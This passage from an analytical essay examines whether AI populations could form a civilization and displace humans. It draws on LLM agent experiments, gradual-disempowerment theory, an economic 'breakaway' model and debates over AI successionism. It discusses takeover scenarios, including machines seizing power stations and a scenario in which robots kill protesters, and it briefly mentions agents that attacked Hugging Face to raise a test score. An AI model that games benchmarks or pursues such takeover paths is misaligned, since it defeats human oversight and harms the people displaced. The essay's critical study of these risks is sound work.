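*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that gives a small example of how values might change across generations of AI agents. The agents played a game in which they could give to one another. After each round, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers, for ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5, and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment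 could not separate the effect of selection from a tendency of the models to drift in one direction when they wrote new strategies, but either would be enough to change what the tenth generation valued.

### Purposes that nobody set

The defender of premise 5 assumes that a group's purposes must come from somebody. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested the simpler case of whether a group of language models can settle on a convention that nobody chose. They paired agents at random within a group of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five meetings, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by about the fifteenth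 round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. Choosing between Q and M, agents built on one version of Llama, Meta's open model, at first picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third meeting they picked it 56.3 per cent of the time, because they treated successes and failures with the two letters differently. Groups that began in complete agreement on Q later switched to M, even though no agent was promoting it. In other groups, the researchers added agents that always used the less popular letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to change the convention, depending on the model and the letter.

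So a group can have a tendency that none of its members has alone, and can return to it after a disturbance. This is a purpose only in the sense that a thermostat has one. The researchers had set the reward for matching, and no agent had any reason to care which letter won. Curing a disease or exploring a planet is a different sort of purpose, because members have to understand it and work towards it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to that, but their goal was to get a better score on a test that someone else had set.

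### Following orders after everyone has died

In Ray Bradbury's story *There Will Come Soft Rains* (1950), an automatic house keeps cooking breakfast and running baths after a nuclear war has killed the family. Few people would say that the house still contained a household. Now suppose the last people on Earth had ordered machines to keep the power on, look after the libraries, and continue the work of science, and the machines were still obeying three hundred years later.

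If the machines only repeat what they did on the first day, they are like Bradbury's house on the scale of a planet, and there is a strong case for premise 5. But they could not continue scientific research by repetition. They would have to decide which questions were worth asking, how much electricity to use for astronomy, and what to do when two orders conflicted. After three centuries, most of what they did would result from their own decisions, and the people who gave the orders could not have imagined much of it.

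Benedictine monks have followed a rule written by a man long dead for nearly 1,500 years, and people still regard them as having purposes of their own. But unlike machines that can't revise their orders, each monk accepts the rule and could leave, and the Benedictines can reinterpret it when circumstances change. Machines that could examine an order, see that it no longer served any good and replace it would come close to choosing their own goals, as people do. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for machines that could never revise their orders and much less so for machines that could, and the definition of a tool doesn't determine which kind people will build.

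### A society with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society with technology and economic output far beyond ours but no conscious beings, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Its parts might be more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but nobody would be there to enjoy any of it.

This example separates purpose from experience, which premise 5 tends to conflate. The systems in Bostrom's society could pursue goals, argue over laws and build on old discoveries. Archaeologists from another planet who dug up its remains would find records, storehouses, monuments and signs of trade, and by Childe's list they would call it a civilization. They could not tell from the ruins whether anyone had ever been happy there. Bostrom calls it a society, though in a sense an uninhabited one, and he finds it terrible because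 it would be worth nothing to anyone inside it. No experiment on agents' votes or conventions can show that an AI society would avoid this.

Whether such a society counts as a civilization does not determine whether it could displace people. Officials of China's Song dynasty regarded the Mongols as barbarians, but the Mongols completed their conquest of the dynasty in 1279. To last, an AI population would need to divide its labour, pass on its skills and stop its members from destroying one another, as a civilization does. Two of the five simulated towns died out within 15 days. But an AI population would not need convictions about what is sacred, or anyone to enjoy the results, to take over the power stations.

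## Replacement through human choices and economic competition

The people who run power stations might hand them over to AI systems, so the systems might never have to seize them. The managers of an electricity grid might let software balance supply and demand, then let it schedule repairs, and eventually stop training engineers. They would be trying to supply cheaper and more reliable electricity, not to get rid of anybody. Changes like this are the hardest test of premise 6, the claim that only something with a motive to replace people would replace them.

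*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society might change in this way, even if AI systems don't seek power or improve suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classes the risk as unintentional, with many agents contributing and no single defining event.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott companies. They also have influence simply because the systems depend on them. For example, a woman can buy coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, about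 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

States also need people. A government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue, and soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers helped to spread schooling and political rights. They contrast this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Culture has depended on people too, because an idea that destroyed every community that adopted it would have had nobody left to pass it on.

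AI could weaken all of these pressures by doing the work, generating the tax revenue, staffing the police and spreading the ideas. Competition would encourage this, much as Hendrycks argues, since a company that waits for a person's approval may lose business to one that doesn't. Expectations could speed it up, because if students think machines will soon do a job, fewer will train for it, which will give employers more reason to buy the machines.

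Changes in one system would affect the others. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby against limits on it and pay for campaigns to make AI more popular. A remedy for a problem in one system could also create a problem in another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

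Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because machines can use the land and energy more profitably. Relative disempowerment alone could amount to replacement, since people might live comfortably and still not matter to how society works.

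*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario that ends in human extinction. Language models take over business correspondence, robots become common and win legal rights, and by 2030 robots begin to join the workforce as legal persons. The robots become the main producers and consumers, and eventually outnumber human voters. Landowners in more and more regions find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most people starve.

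The dates already look too early, given how little humanoid robots can do. The machines in the story also kill people who protest violently, so it involves more intent than Critch and Tsimerman suggest. But the starvation doesn't require hostile machines. If a field earns 500 a year from wheat and 800 from solar power, its owner has a reason to stop growing wheat, whether or not the machines using the electricity want anything.

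### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse and overlook that people who lose their jobs or independence also organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

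Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so AI may spread at different speeds and on different terms. Expectations can also change the outcome. People who think AI will displace them may act before it does, just as depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that such expectations could cause.

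This is a good objection to the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The Luddites lost, while the screenwriters won some protections in 2023 because the studios could not make their programmes without them. Their success fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which refusing to work is powerful only while somebody needs the work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop unrest early. No state has yet automated its forces to that extent, so resistance is more likely to work if it comes soon.

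### People would still own the machines

If robots did all the work, their owners would receive the income, and today the owners are people. Kulveit and colleagues answer this point with the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and power but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs.

A family can lose influence in this way even while it gets richer. Suppose it earns 10 per cent a year on its shares and spends half of that, while all other owners of capital earn 10 per cent and reinvest everything. After 15 years the family's wealth has doubled, but its share of the total has halved. Human owners' combined share could shrink in the same way if the rest of the capital belonged to AI-run companies or funds that reinvested all their earnings.

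The example of the aristocracy is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Most aristocrats did not starve, and they lost power to other people. They also held much of their wealth in land, whereas a modern pension fund can own a small part of nearly every company.

A more serious difficulty is that ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the possibility that people become too weak to preserve their property rights. Ownership therefore can't substitute for the political power that protects it. It also does little for the many people who own almost nothing, unless governments spread shares more widely.

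### AI advisers and agreements

People might use AI to defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would argue faithfully for a person's interests and be fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. A tenant could have an AI adviser as capable as her landlord's, and a voter could ask an AI how a 900-page bill would affect his town.

Even faithful advisers could make matters worse if each served only one client. Suppose two rival companies require a person to approve every major decision, and each earns 10 a year while both keep this rule. If only one drops it, that company takes customers from its rival and earns 12, while the rival earns 5. If both drop it, they make costly mistakes that nobody catches, and each earns 8. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by dropping the rule (12 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 5), so an honest adviser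 will recommend dropping it. Both companies then earn 8 instead of 10, although neither adviser gave bad advice.

An agreement could prevent this. If the companies or a government imposed a penalty of 4 for dropping the rule, each company would do better to keep it, whatever the other did. AI advisers might help negotiate such agreements and check that everyone follows them. Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that controlling AI will become a large part of human work probably depends on rules like this wherever control is expensive.

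Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, and propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they will try to get round it, and if some countries refuse to join, the strongest economies may become those where people have the least influence. These are reasons to expect coordination to be difficult, but not impossible. In the example, any penalty above 3 was enough, because 3 was the most a company could gain by dropping the rule.

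### When automation pays for itself

Workers also matter to automation because some of the money that companies invest in machines comes from what workers save from their wages. If automation reduced wages quickly, it could cut off part of its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without that money, a point they call "breakaway".

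Their model divides income into three parts: wages, income from physical capital such as buildings and machinery, and income from "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do work people would otherwise do. Artificial labour resembles ordinary labour in what it produces, but investors can own it and pay for more of it. Breakaway occurs when the savings from the two kinds of non-wage income are enough to keep the whole system in repair and to go on automating at a required pace. In symbols, the condition is

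B = σ_K·Y_K + σ_Λ·Y_Λ − T ≥ 0

Here Y_K is income from physical capital, Y_Λ is income from artificial labour, and each σ is the fraction of the corresponding income that its recipients save. T is the lowest cost of the necessary maintenance and further automation, and B is what is left over.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 40 goes to wages, 40 to physical capital and 20 to artificial labour. Owners who save 30 per cent of their 60 save 18. If T is 20, B is −2, and automation still needs a little of the workers' savings. Some years later, companies have automated more tasks and output has fallen to 95, with 20 going to wages, 38 to physical capital and 37 to artificial labour. The owners now save 30 per cent of 75, or 22.5. If T has risen to 21, B is 1.5, and automation no longer needs the workers' savings, even though the economy is smaller and wages have halved. Edhan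 and Hellman prove that this can happen because a shift in income towards owners can outweigh a fall in total income.

Breakaway does not always mean lower wages. When investors add artificial labour without automating new kinds of task, total wages fall only if companies can easily substitute it for people. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies switch between the two as their relative prices change. Total wages fall if this elasticity is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. In the example, α is 0.4, so the threshold is 2.5.

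People who still have jobs may also do well even when most others have none. Suppose every job consists of three essential tasks, and a person keeps the job as long as machines can't do all three. If machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, spread randomly across jobs, people keep about 27 per cent of the jobs. If machines can do 99 per cent, people keep about 3 per cent. Edhan and Hellman show that average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise even as total wages shrink towards zero.

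The model assumes that artificial labour can be owned but does not specify who owns it. Its saving rates apply to kinds of income, not kinds of people, so a nurse counts as a worker when she saves from her salary and as an owner when she saves from her dividends. Breakaway could therefore happen whether a few families own all the robots or every citizen has an equal share, though only the first case would leave most people without an income.

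An economy can reach breakaway while some tasks still need people, so breakaway is not the same as physical self-sufficiency. It also leaves room for human choice as long as the owners are human. If the owners in the example chose to save 25 per cent instead of 30, they would save 18.75, which is less than T, and automation would again need workers' savings. The simplest version of Edhan and Hellman's model assumes that companies never reverse automation, but a government could require them to.

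### What happened to the horses

Some economists, including Wassily Leontief in the 1980s, have compared workers to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, because engines could pull ploughs and wagons more cheaply. Earlier machines had not had this effect. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a similar course for human wages, which rise at first as machines take over some tasks and then collapse shortly before machines can do them all.

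The comparison with horses is a poor forecast, because horses could not vote, strike or own shares in the companies that made tractors. Breeders also controlled the number of horses, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. Retired people are a better guide to what might happen to humans who aren't needed for work. They do little paid work, yet in many countries they have secure incomes and a great deal of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still needs the pensioners' children, who pay taxes and expect pensions of their own. No state has yet existed that needed none of its citizens, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would treat them.

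The horses are still useful as evidence about motives. Farmers bought tractors to plough more land for less money, and hardly any did so to reduce the number of horses. The engines themselves had no motives. Premise 6 would be true of this case only if "a motive to replace" included wanting cheaper ploughing, and human motives of that kind are very common. The United States has several million horses again today, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them. People nobody needed might also survive because somebody was fond of them, but that would depend on whoever was in charge.

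### Those who would welcome a successor

Some people regard AI as the rightful heir to humanity. Sigal Samuel calls them "AI successionists" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). They see AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution", according to her definition as quoted in Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Successionists think AI systems might become morally better than people, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. They would hand the world over to AI even if humanity then died out.

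The best-known scientist to defend succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2023 talk he argued that succession to AI was inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting.

Elon Musk's position is harder to place. On 5 October 2026 Musk, who owns an AI company, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace people, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The metaphor makes humanity sound like a preliminary stage, though Musk did not say that people should disappear.

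Torres thinks the word "successionism" obscures a wider movement. Many technologists reject replacement by AI but want humans to give way to "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves, perhaps merged with machines or copied into computers. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually said that it should, then spoke of wanting people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. If an uploaded mind kept its owner's desires, it would want to survive, so the argument that machines have no such motive would not apply to it.

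Critics of succession dispute both its value and its practicality. Samuel calls for "a new humanism" to oppose it. A reader commenting on *The memetics of AI successionism* raised the practical objection that "the AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". Anyone who wants to hand control to a wise and gentle successor must choose it before knowing how it will behave when nobody can overrule it.

A comment on *Alignment and succession* considers the milder proposal of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. The commenter thinks anyone who prefers this is crazy, because such a society could not sustain itself. But he can imagine people later feeling that a more advanced Claude was so compassionate and intelligent that it deserved to take their place. Support for replacement seems more likely to come from such feelings than from theories about cosmic evolution,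 since people already grow attached to chatbots.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because they relieve distress. It is painful to believe both that AI is advancing and that it may end in disaster, and believing that replacement would be noble, or at least inevitable, eases that pain. This may be true of some people who build AI, though a comforting belief can still be correct. On this account, the motive for replacement comes from the psychology of the people who favor it, so AI systems would not need ambitions of their own to replace humans.

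### Giving up control without wanting to

Some people expect a handover to AI but don't look forward to it. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI laboratory says that rule by a superintelligent AI is "not my preferred outcome". He thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence from arriving, and he sees no alternative to AI rule once it does. He considers AI rule much better than everyone dying.

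His resignation could help bring about what he expects, since engineers who think they can't stop something are unlikely to try. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a more economic argument from an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon". He says that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, so organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever they first intended.

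The heads of the leading companies reject the idea in public. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in May 2026 that the company wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them". When Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, which he said people should refuse even if it made better decisions. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks AI should often do, except for building new AI systems without meaningful human supervision, which he does not expect to be safe.

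Mowshowitz accepts that this has long been Amodei's public position, but complains that the companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. The only good alternative he knows of is not building it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that trustworthy AI systems will help people monitor the others. Mowshowitz says Barak's approach needs a limit on the pace of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

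Amodei's distinction is clear when somebody proposes putting an AI in charge of a country. It is much less clear in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, where a minister asks an AI which law to pass, then how to write it, and eventually what the existing law means. Each request is for help with a task, and parliament never votes to hand over power. People could interrupt this process at almost any stage, but only if they noticed it and could still do the work themselves. A parliament whose staff can still draft a law without AI could take the job back within weeks, but one that had stopped training its staff to do this twenty years earlier would first have to find somebody to teach them.
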